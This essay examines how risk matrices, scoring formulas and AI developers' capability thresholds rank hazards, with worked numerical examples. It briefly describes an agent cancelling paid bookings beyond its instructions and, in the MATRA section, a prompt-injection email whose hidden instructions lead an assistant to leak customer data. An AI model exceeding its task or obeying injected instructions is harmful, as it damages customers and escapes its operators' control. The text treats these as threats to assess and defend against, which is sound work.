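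Some matrices measure likelihood by how often something has happened before, so a catastrophe without precedent always gets the lowest likelihood score. Wolters Kluwer's *risk matrices* describes how these events can "fall off" the grid and get less attention than they deserve. Nearly every serious misuse of a new AI model would get the lowest likelihood score on the day of release.

### Thirty petroleum papers and a list of 24 problems

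To learn how engineers use matrices in practice, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a database of petroleum papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They kept papers from 2000 onwards that both recommended matrices and showed one, then removed repeated examples, which left 30. Most of these had inconsistently coloured grids, with some red cells representing smaller risks than some yellow ones.

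They also found that in 25 of the 30 papers a higher number meant a more likely or more serious event, while in the other five a lower number did. The choice of direction can change the ranking. If the AI developer numbered its five levels from 1 for the most likely or serious to 5 for the least, the refund advice would score 1 × 4 = 4, the misuse 5 × 1 = 5 and the leak 3 × 2 = 6. The lowest score would then be the most urgent, so the leak would drop from first to last, although none of the estimates had changed.

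The ranking also depends on where the bands begin. Thomas and colleagues varied the width of the bands and found that a small change could greatly alter the priorities. On the developer's grid, if the third likelihood band began at 25% instead of 10%, the leak's score would fall from 12 to 8 and the refund advice would become the top priority. The SPE summary notes that no scientific method exists for choosing the bands, and that many engineers simply use those in their company's documents.

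Krisper's paper collects 24 problems and sorts them by five phases of an assessment: choosing the factors, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the results and making decisions. The number is somewhat inflated, because several entries describe the same loss of information from different angles. But the list shows how errors accumulate. For example, an analyst who is very unsure about a likelihood still has to choose one band. The band doesn't record that doubt, so someone who later sees only the final score can't tell whether it came from good data or a guess.

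Giving a borderline hazard the higher rating can be expensive. In car safety, engineers rate how often drivers are exposed to a hazard, and Krisper notes that the standard offers "a few times a year" for most drivers and "once a month or more" for an average driver as neighbouring ratings. It is unclear which one applies to a hazard drivers meet six times a year. Choosing the lower rating can reduce the required safety level by one step, which, according to Krisper, halves the development work. Engineers under pressure to save money would have a strong reason to choose it.

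Krisper's research group is developing a quantitative method, and the paper argues for replacing matrices altogether. But it acknowledges that some of the 24 problems also affect quantitative methods. An analyst who estimates probabilities can also forget an important factor, and may wait years to find out whether an estimate was accurate.

### Evidence from real data and real readers

Cox's proofs hold for any risk matrix that meets their assumptions. They don't show how often using a matrix leads organisations to make bad decisions, which depends on the risks those organisations face and on what else they consider.

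Vatanpour and colleagues tested the negative-correlation result on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. They used Canadian estimates of how common each infection was between 1987 and 1996, which ranged from less than one in a million donors to 90%. They rated the severity of each infection on a scale from 10 to 100,000. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the data had the negative correlation Cox warned about.

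Range compression was easy to find, since the "low" category contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But the matrix did not put any larger risk in a lower category than a smaller one. To produce such a reversal, the researchers had to invent four data points using a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated "medium" with values of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus rated "low" had a value of 10 on the same curve. The researchers concluded that the problem was genuine but limited in practice. However, they tested only 12 infections, and their grid used logarithmic scales, which prevent some of the errors.

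*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with members of the British public. In the first, 1,426 people saw two flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short text. Each likelihood level was about five times the one before. Participants then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

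People with the standard matrix got 7.6 questions right on average, and people with the text got 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Only people with the growing-cell matrix did significantly better than those with the text, and they averaged just 7.75. Each matrix showed only one or two risks, so the experiment may understate how much a matrix helps people comparing 20.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the labels on the scales. Some participants saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups had been told that each level was five times the previous one. The average score was 7.6 with the 1-to-5 labels and 10.4 with the new ones. The improvement remained when the researchers removed the questions that people could answer by reading the new labels directly. The new labels also helped people who had no grid, and they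 seem to have helped more than the grid did. One group that read a text with the new labels averaged 10.9, close to the best matrix group's 11.05.

Colour may also affect decisions. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, report that people looking at coloured grids preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. This bias was most common among the most numerate people, who are also the most likely to use matrices at work. It would lead them to choose the developer's refund safeguard, which saves $3,000 and changes the colour, over the leak safeguard, which saves $180,000 but leaves the colour unchanged. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform rather than persuade.

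None of these experiments followed an organisation to see whether its matrix led to fewer or smaller losses. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same 30 petroleum papers, identifies whether matrices lead to better decisions as the key open question. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that they do. That isn't evidence that organisations would do better without matrices, since an organisation that gave up its matrix might replace it with nothing. But matrices have been used for decades, so their supporters have had plenty of time to test them.

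### Repairs and what they leave unsolved

The most useful repair is to make each band a fixed multiple of the one below it and to add the ranks instead of multiplying them. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales because they separate hazards of very different sizes better than linear ones do. Suppose the developer ranks likelihoods of at least 10% as 5, those from 1% to 10% as 4, and so on down to 1 for anything under 0.01%, and ranks losses from 1, for $10,000 to $100,000, up to 8, for $100 billion to $1 trillion. One more point on either scale now means a risk about ten times as large. The table compares the results with the two earlier versions.

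| Risk | Expected loss in a year | Original score (highest is worst) | Reversed scale (lowest is worst) | Tenfold bands, ranks added (highest is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund advice | $47,500 | 10 | 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Data leak | $400,000 | 12 | 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Catastrophic misuse | $500 million | 5 | 5 | 3 + 8 = 11 |

The last column ranks the three risks correctly, and numbering the levels in the other direction wouldn't change their order. Two risks are ranked correctly if their scores are at least two points apart, but a one-point difference can be misleading. For example, a 99% chance of losing $9 million scores 8 and a 10% chance of losing $10 million scores 9, although the expected loss from the first is almost nine times as large.

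This guarantee fails in the lowest likelihood band, which still has no lower limit. If the real chance of the misuse were one in a million, its expected loss would be $100,000, a quarter of the leak's, but it would still score 9 and rank above the leak. The developer could add more bands at the bottom, but then someone would have to judge whether the chance of an attack is one in 10,000 or one in a million, and no grid design makes that judgment easier.

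Logarithmic scales are also harder to read. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, while 93% correctly interpreted linear ones. Their own experiment suggests that labels such as 1, 5, 25 and 125 would help. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register adopted their design with growing cells, according to Sutherland and Protopopescu.

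A related repair is to calculate the colours from a formula. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, advises designers to identify the risk model behind their matrix and use it to map the levels to rankings. The developer would calculate the expected losses each cell can contain and colour it to match, rather than colouring cells by eye. This removes careless errors, such as the cell that broke weak consistency, but not the reversals that follow from the shape of a grid, which remain in the 3×3 pattern.

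Organisations can also give the worst severity level top priority at any likelihood, as the EDPS does and Wolters Kluwer suggests. Such a grid violates Cox's conditions, because it can rate a one-in-a-billion event above a common and damaging one. An organisation might reasonably accept that if it fears ruin more than waste. But *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a conference paper on two methods for analysing accidents at chemical plants, warns that rating severe but unlikely events too strictly can lead to drastic safeguards that may not be warranted. People can imagine a route to disaster from many AI abilities, so half of a developer's listed risks could end up in the top category. The developer would then need another way to rank them.

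Some defenders accept the faults and argue that critics expect too much of a matrix. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) sees a matrix as a tool for sorting a long list of risks into rough groups and getting people to talk. Talbot argues that it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk is third or fourth, because it needs attention either way. Talbot, who helped to build software for making matrices, adds that choosing safeguards is the manager's job and that most of the faults arise only if people use a matrix on its own. In a later article, Talbot points out that Cox recommended using matrices with caution and did not call for abandoning them.

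This is a fair defence against complaints about small errors, but it works less well for the developer, whose largest risk was ranked last. Screening is safe only if it keeps the largest risks on the list, and a grid is least reliable when the largest risks are also the rarest. Talbot also argues that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards. That may be true when nobody has good estimates, but when estimates exist, as they do for the developer's three risks, multiplication ranks them easily.

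Talbot's conditions for using a matrix well are sensible. Each entry should name the event, who or what causes the harm, what is at risk, and the consequence. "Compromise of sensitive information" is too vague to rate, because it could mean espionage by a competitor or an employee posting the wrong file. Teams should define likelihood and consequence levels precisely enough that people working separately would reach similar ratings, and should compare each safeguard's cost with its benefit. That comparison would have corrected the developer's choice between the two safeguards, but once a team has the figures to make it, the matrix adds little to the decision.

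A risk matrix may still add something to the discussion. In one of Talbot's examples, a team considers the risk of an employee slipping on water from a leaking pipe in the kitchen. They first rate it as unlikely, then check the records and find that it has happened more than seven times in ten years. The risk rating rises only from "very low" to "low", but the team has learned that slips are more common than they thought. Talbot adds that a plumber would probably be cheap anyway. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when oil industry practitioners made a similar case for matrices as communication tools, Bratvold replied that using them meant "we are having the wrong conversation".

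The developer could keep the discussion that the matrix prompts, and reduce the misranking, by using two lists. It would rate everyday risks on the grid with tenfold bands, and separately analyze any risk that could plausibly cost more than, say, $1 billion, however unlikely that risk seemed. The misuse risk would then reach the people who can deal with it, though they would still have to find out whether the 0.5% estimate is roughly right.

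## Scores built from points and formulas

A risk matrix combines two ratings, but analysts often want to include more, such as how easily someone would notice a failure or how fast the harm would arrive. They commonly give each factor points and combine them into one score with a formula. Some formulas multiply the points, while others add them, average them or take the highest. The choice of formula can affect the ranking as much as the ratings do.

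### The risk priority number

The best-known score of this kind is the risk priority number, the scoring step in many versions of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The team rates every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the ratings:

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection rating means that existing checks would probably miss the failure. The table shows fictional ratings for two failures of the pharmacy's chatbot.

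| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a parent the adult dose for a child | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| Gives the wrong opening hours on public holidays | 2 | 10 | 6 | 120 |

Both failures score 120, although the first could kill a child and the second wastes a customer's afternoon. If the pharmacy had a rule to fix everything above 100, a team could avoid fixing either one by changing its detection rating from 6 to 5, which would lower its score to 100.

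The ratings are ranks, as in a risk matrix, so multiplying them can mislead. If parents or pharmacists catch 80 of 100 wrong doses instead of 90, the number that reach a child doubles. But changing the detection rating from 5 to 6 always raises the score by a fifth, however many more wrong doses get through.

The scale also looks more precise than it is. It runs from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 of those numbers can occur, and none falls between 900 and 1,000. In 2019 the American and German car industry groups AIAG and VDA dropped the risk priority number from their joint FMEA handbook. They replaced it with a table that sorts failures into high, medium and low priority and gives the most weight to severity.

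### NVIDIA's hazard score

The chip company NVIDIA also publishes AI models and scores their hazards with a similar formula. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage process. In the first stage, NVIDIA rates a model from 1 to 5 for intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and keeps the highest rating. A retail model that acts without a user's approval therefore gets a 5, even though retail is in the lowest category of use. It then needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee.

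The detailed assessment gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
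| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Simkin and colleagues call the sum of duration and speed of onset "severity", but neither factor measures how much harm occurs. One death, a thousand deaths and the loss of a family's holiday photos are all permanent and can all be instantaneous, so they can each get the maximum score of 4.

This can rank a nuisance above a catastrophe. Suppose a model might help someone carry out a deadly attack. The frequency is very low, but every other factor is at its worst, so the score is 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, the highest possible for a hazard with a very low frequency. Now suppose a chatbot is often rude to customers, at random and without warning, but the effect is transient and easy to detect. Its score is 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 25.

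The document's own template shows how easily a score can stop matching the ratings behind it. In the template, disinformation scores 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards. The points cannot produce 49, because the two highest possible scores are 64 and 48. To get from 48 to 5 with the three safeguards listed, the filter that blocks toxic prompts would have to reduce the frequency from "high" to "very low". The template is only an illustration, but a manager who saw "49" and "5" in a real assessment would have no reason to ask whether the filter worked that well.

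Simkin and colleagues write that the exact score for a single risk offers little insight, and that the aim is to compare risks across models and types of harm. But the size of the harm matters most in such comparisons.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government uses a formula that adds points instead of multiplying them. Its departments must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit. The questions cover topics such as the people affected, the type of decision, the data and whether the effects are reversible. Riskier answers earn more points, and the impact level depends on the total as a percentage of the maximum. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%.

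A second group of questions covers safeguards, such as consulting outsiders or testing the data for bias. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards gets a 15% deduction from its risk score, and one that earns less gets no deduction.

Suppose a system for sorting benefit claims has a risk score of 54%, which puts it at Level III. It stays there if it earns 79% of the safeguard points, but drops to Level II if it earns 80%. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while a system at the lower levels can decide by itself, so one more "yes" to a question about paperwork could remove the human from the decision.

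Adding points also lets harmless answers offset an alarming one. A system that could do irreversible damage to people's health may still get a modest total if it uses simple software and little personal data. An assessor would have to read the individual answers to notice the danger. In Canada the public can read them too, because departments have to publish their results.

### CVSS and its AI versions

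Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws in software from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which is still in wide use, calculates the basic score for a flaw that affects only one system as follows:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × V × L × P × U

Score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. If there is no impact, the score is 0. The other four letters stand for how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs, and whether a user has to do something first. A flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit to take complete control has an impact of about 5.9 and an exploitability of about 3.9. It scores 9.8, which is "critical". If the attack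 works only when a user clicks a link, U falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8, which is "high".

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) uses weights that its designers chose to make the results match experts' judgement. The weights have two decimals but are not measured probabilities. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the equation with a lookup table that also came from expert comparisons. The basic score describes how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it, so a 9.8 on a forgotten test server may matter less than a 6 on a payment system.

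OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has adapted CVSS for AI agents as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System. A 2025 draft scores ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, memory and use of tools, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. It averages their total with the CVSS score, then multiplies the result by a factor for how far attackers have developed the exploit. The averaging can lower the score of a severe flaw. If an agent's features total only 2 points, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 gets (9.8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5.9 before the multiplication. That would be "medium" on the CVSS scale, although the flaw still gives an attacker the same control.

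CVSS fits jailbreaks less well. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it can work even when the model's software has no flaw. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style scale for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

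Anthropic had published a draft of its own that summer, limited to cybersecurity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS. The draft has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
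- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Assessors add the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, but if the capability gain is zero, they stop and the level is 0. This prevents a useless trick from earning points for being well known. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores fits that aim, as it does in a matrix with tenfold bands, but only if one point represents a similar multiple on every axis.

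Capability gain depends on when the jailbreak is assessed. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. No other tool could have found it at that time, so the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score zero. Jailbreak scores from different years are therefore hard to compare, and assessors need to agree on which tools attackers already have.

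### BenchRisk

BenchRisk applies the same kind of arithmetic to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model, along with 196 measures against these failures.

Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgement, and a likelihood that starts at 1. Each measure the benchmark has adopted removes a fraction of one or both. The benchmark earns points for the risk removed, so a higher score is better. For example, one failure is that developers can run a test as often as they like and tune their models to it. This has a severity of 0.8, and refusing to run the test on demand cuts its likelihood by 0.7, which leaves a risk of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and earns 0.56 points.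 AILuminate, a safety benchmark, gets these points, but WinoGrande, a test of common sense, does not.

BenchRisk converts the points into scores from 0 to 100 on five dimensions. AILuminate has the highest average, at 74. WinoGrande is third with 51, but it scores only 4 for longevity, which means its results are likely to become unreliable as developers train on the questions. McGregor and colleagues report the lowest of the five scores next to the average, and the lowest score is more useful to someone who needs a test to last for years.

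Starting every likelihood at 1 is cautious, but it treats common and rare failures alike until somebody adopts a measure. The formula can also count the same protection twice. If two measures each halve a likelihood, BenchRisk reduces it to a quarter, which is correct if they work independently. But if both are checks for faulty questions and catch the same half of them, the likelihood falls only to a half.

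It is not yet clear whether the scores predict how benchmarks perform. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly AI models improved on seven benchmarks. Models improved most slowly on the one with a high longevity score, but seven benchmarks are far too few to draw a conclusion.

### Highest and lowest ratings in MATRA

A formula can also pick out one rating and ignore the rest. In *MATRA*, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) use such a formula to assess attacks on AI agents. They try it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in an imagined business where the assistant answers customers' emails and can query the customer database.

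The analyst first keeps only the possible attackers who have a credible motive and a way to reach the system. This is a scoping step, so an attacker whose motive the analyst overlooks never gets a rating. Accidents don't need a motive, and Van hamme and colleagues want analysts to include them for any agent that acts by itself. In one of their scenarios, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and the agent also cancels paid ones.

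For each remaining attacker, the analyst draws a tree of the stages an attack requires and the alternative routes through each stage. The analyst rates the likelihood of each route as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the existing safeguards. Each stage gets the rating of its most likely route, because an attacker will choose the easiest one, and the whole attack gets the rating of its least likely stage, because it fails if any stage fails. A three-by-three matrix then combines the attack's likelihood with its impact to give a score from 1 to 9.

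Suppose a customer sends an email with hidden instructions to steal other customers' data. The attack has two stages: the agent has to follow the instructions, and the data has to leave the system. Both stages and the impact are rated high, so the score is 9. Isolating the agent's command line from the network blocks one way out, but the score rightly stays at 9 because the agent can still send the data by email or in a chat message. Restricting who the agent can email and cleaning its messages as well reduces the second stage's rating to low and the score to 3.

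The rule works less well when the likelihoods are in the middle. The table compares it with the actual probabilities, assuming the routes are independent and each has a 50% chance of success.

| Attack | MATRA's rule | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three required stages with one route each | 50% | 12.5% |
| One stage with three alternative routes | 50% | 87.5% |
| Three required stages with three routes each | 50% | 67% |

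In the first row, the attacker has to succeed three times, which has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The rule gives 50%, four times the correct figure. In the second row, the attacker fails only if all three routes fail, which also has a chance of 12.5%. The chance of success is therefore 87.5%, and the rule's figure is too low. The two errors partly cancel in the third row, but an analyst can't rely on that.

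Taking the lowest rating is exact only if anyone who can manage the hardest stage will also manage the others. Otherwise it overstates the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The rule also hides the value of extra safeguards. Suppose an attack has three independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success. If the defender cuts one stage to 25%, the rule's answer falls to 25%. Cutting a second stage to 25% halves the real probability from 6.25% to about 3%, but the rule's answer stays at 25%.

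Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They advise analysts to look at the full set of paths as well as the easiest one, and leave a more formal method for later work.

### Weights and double counting

Schemes that add or average many ratings need weights, and the weights can determine which item ranks first. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) grades AI companies' risk management rather than hazards, but the arithmetic is the same. Risk analysis and evaluation counts for 25% of the total. Within it, setting a risk tolerance counts for 35%, and 80% of that depends on how the company defines its tolerance. Three criteria split that 80% equally, so each is worth about 2.3% of the total.

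Google DeepMind and xAI both scored 31% for risk analysis and evaluation. But Google DeepMind got 3% for risk tolerance and xAI got 57%, so xAI must have done much worse on the other parts of the score. If risk tolerance counted for 50% instead of 35%, and the other parts shrank in proportion, xAI would score about 37% and Google DeepMind about 25%. Among the five companies graded, xAI would rise from joint third to first. Both weights seem reasonable, and no experiment could show which is correct.

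The three criteria also overlap. One is met if a company defines its tolerance at least in words, another if it does so at least partly in numbers, and the third if it does so fully in numbers. A company with a fully numerical tolerance can earn credit under all three. The overlap may be a deliberate way to give partial credit, but it means that a single decision counts three times.

One way to test any such score is to recalculate it with other plausible weights. The weights hardly matter if the same items stay at the top, but otherwise the ranking mostly reflects the preferences of whoever set them.

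### Sorting many items, and whether raters agree

Point scores are most useful when people have to sort a large number of similar items. A security team with 5,000 software flaws can't discuss each one, but with CVSS it can at least assess them all by the same criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to the safety policies of 12 AI companies, for a total of 780 ratings. The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. These scores are crude, but the individual ratings show each company what its policy lacks. The paper also includes a quotation and the reasoning for every rating, so a company can dispute specific ratings.

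Raters can answer the same questions differently. McGregor and colleagues tested this by having five of their co-authors separately score BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. The raters decided whether BBQ had adopted each of the 196 measures. All five agreed on 117, one dissented on 33, and two dissented on 46. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. McGregor and colleagues call this moderate.

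Agreement in ordinary use could well be worse. These raters had helped to develop the method, and they only had to answer yes or no about a single benchmark. All five also took the severities and fractions as given, and would have had more to disagree about if they had chosen those numbers themselves. The disagreements came mostly from mistakes and from questions that called for subjective judgement. For the published scores, a second reviewer checked each benchmark and discussed any differences with the first, which should catch many of the mistakes.

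### Incentives to shade the score

People who know the formula can aim for the score instead of the safety it is supposed to measure. Stelling and colleagues note that they assess whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A company could therefore raise its score by adding a few paragraphs to its policy.

BenchRisk plans to let benchmark authors score their own work without providing evidence. McGregor and colleagues argue that authors know details outsiders can't see, and that a paper they wrote would be no stronger evidence than their direct statement. This is reasonable if the authors are honest, but an author who wants a better score only has to answer "yes" more often, and nobody would check.

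The conflict is sharper for jailbreaks, because a company that rates one as severe may have to fix it quickly or withdraw a model. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of what they find, and set their own deadlines for improving safeguards. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this problem by letting assessors raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if no fix is available soon, but never lower it. A company could still give a jailbreak low ratings on the four axes.

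Publishing the separate ratings makes this harder to hide. CVSS scores normally come with a short code that lists the rating for each factor. A security team that thinks a flaw is easier to exploit than the vendor's rating suggests can change that rating and recalculate the score.

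## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Developers of frontier AI grade danger mainly by what a model can do. They publish the grades in policies called safety frameworks, which twelve companies had by 2025. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, its developer would have to add protections even without an estimate of how many novices would try.

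Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

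### From a risk area to a release decision

A developer first chooses which dangers to track, and OpenAI uses five criteria to do this. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

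The last criterion makes scoping depend on scoring, because a danger that nobody knows how to test for stays off the main list however serious it is. OpenAI's "research categories" cover several dangers that don't yet qualify for the main list. OpenAI studies these without setting thresholds.

Next, the developer describes a threat, such as a criminal gang that wants to shut down a power company with a cyberattack but has nobody skilled enough to find a way in. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so a developer may set its thresholds after considering only a few threats.

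A capability threshold marks the point at which a model would remove an obstacle holding back an attacker, such as a criminal gang. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each area of risk. A model reaches "High" if it makes existing ways of causing severe harm easier, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if it creates new ways of causing such harm.

The developer then tests the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier thought that Astra might reach this level and confirmed it with further tests.

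OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at High, and also during development for one at Critical, because a thief or the model itself could cause harm before any customer has access. OpenAI's staff describe these protections in a Safeguards Report, introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide, then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

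### Which harms get a grade

The three companies track different dangers. The table shows which ones have thresholds in the versions described above.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
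| Models that act against their developers | Research category | Yes | Yes, as an early approach |
| Harmful manipulation of people | No | No | Yes |

A model like Astra would therefore cross a cybersecurity threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, whose policy doesn't set one. Anthropic can still test for cyberattacks and restrict them under other rules, but outsiders can't compare the two companies' cybersecurity grades because only OpenAI gives them.

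None of these frameworks grades wrong medical doses, biased hiring decisions or fraud against individual customers. Anthropic states that its policy covers only catastrophic risks, and that its usage rules and research on societal impacts address other harms. A short list lets a company concentrate on its worst dangers, but the company cannot use the framework to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on reducing the risk from biological weapons or from wrong doses.

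Laws can require a longer list. Manipulation, for instance, is one of the four risks that the EU Code of Practice makes compulsory. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. OpenAI also has a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers "catastrophic" risks under California's law and "systemic" risks under the EU's. To know which hazards OpenAI considers, a reader has to look at both of its frameworks.

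### Baselines and competitors

Thresholds often compare what people could do with a model to what they could do without it, so they need a baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

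Comparing models with a fixed baseline year prevents small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each year's model makes an attack 30% more likely to succeed than the previous year's model. No single increase looks large, but after five years the attack is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, times as likely to succeed as at the start.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if the rate of AI progress has doubled, or seems about to double, and automation is plausibly the main cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so fitting two years of progress into one would bring an 81-fold gain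 (9 × 9).

Developers can also use competitors as a baseline. In 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this could allow OpenAI to release a "critical risk" model, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Fortune also reported that experts were split over the changes.

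Anthropic had earlier committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. If a model crosses the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it still commits to delaying the model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

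A company may be correct that it adds little to the risk its competitors already pose, but every company can make this argument at once. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively. Anthropic's policy has two partial safeguards against this. The company must acknowledge risks that are significant in absolute terms even if it adds little to them, and the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report if comparisons with rivals play a major role in the decision to proceed.

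### Why a more capable model can be less risky

Like the EU Code's tiers, capability thresholds largely ignore who can use a model and how well its safeguards hold. They can even rank the riskier of two models lower, as a rough formula shows:

Expected successful attacks in a year = would-be attackers × share who get usable access × chance of success with access

Suppose ten groups a year want to carry out a major attack. Model A would give any group that could use it a 2% chance of success despite the victims' defences, but identity checks and filters keep out 99% of them. Model B would give each group only a 0.5% chance, but anyone can download it. The expected number of attacks a year is 10 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.002 with model A and 10 × 1 × 0.005 = 0.05 with model B. Only model A would cross a capability threshold set at a 1% chance of success, although model B, which is a quarter as capable,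 is 25 times as risky.

Test results are also hard to translate into risk. Under an early version of Anthropic's policy, a model reached one boundary if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in at least one attempt in ten. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected in 2024 that this boundary was difficult to quantify as a risk to society. It suggested thresholds such as a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe.

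Developers can argue that nobody could check an estimated probability of catastrophe. Showing from experience alone that the chance is below 0.01% per year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, at the usual 95% confidence level. A company under commercial pressure could also choose whichever unverifiable probability lets it proceed. By contrast, developers can test a model's capabilities on 500 tasks in a few days, before release, and repeat the test if someone disputes the result.

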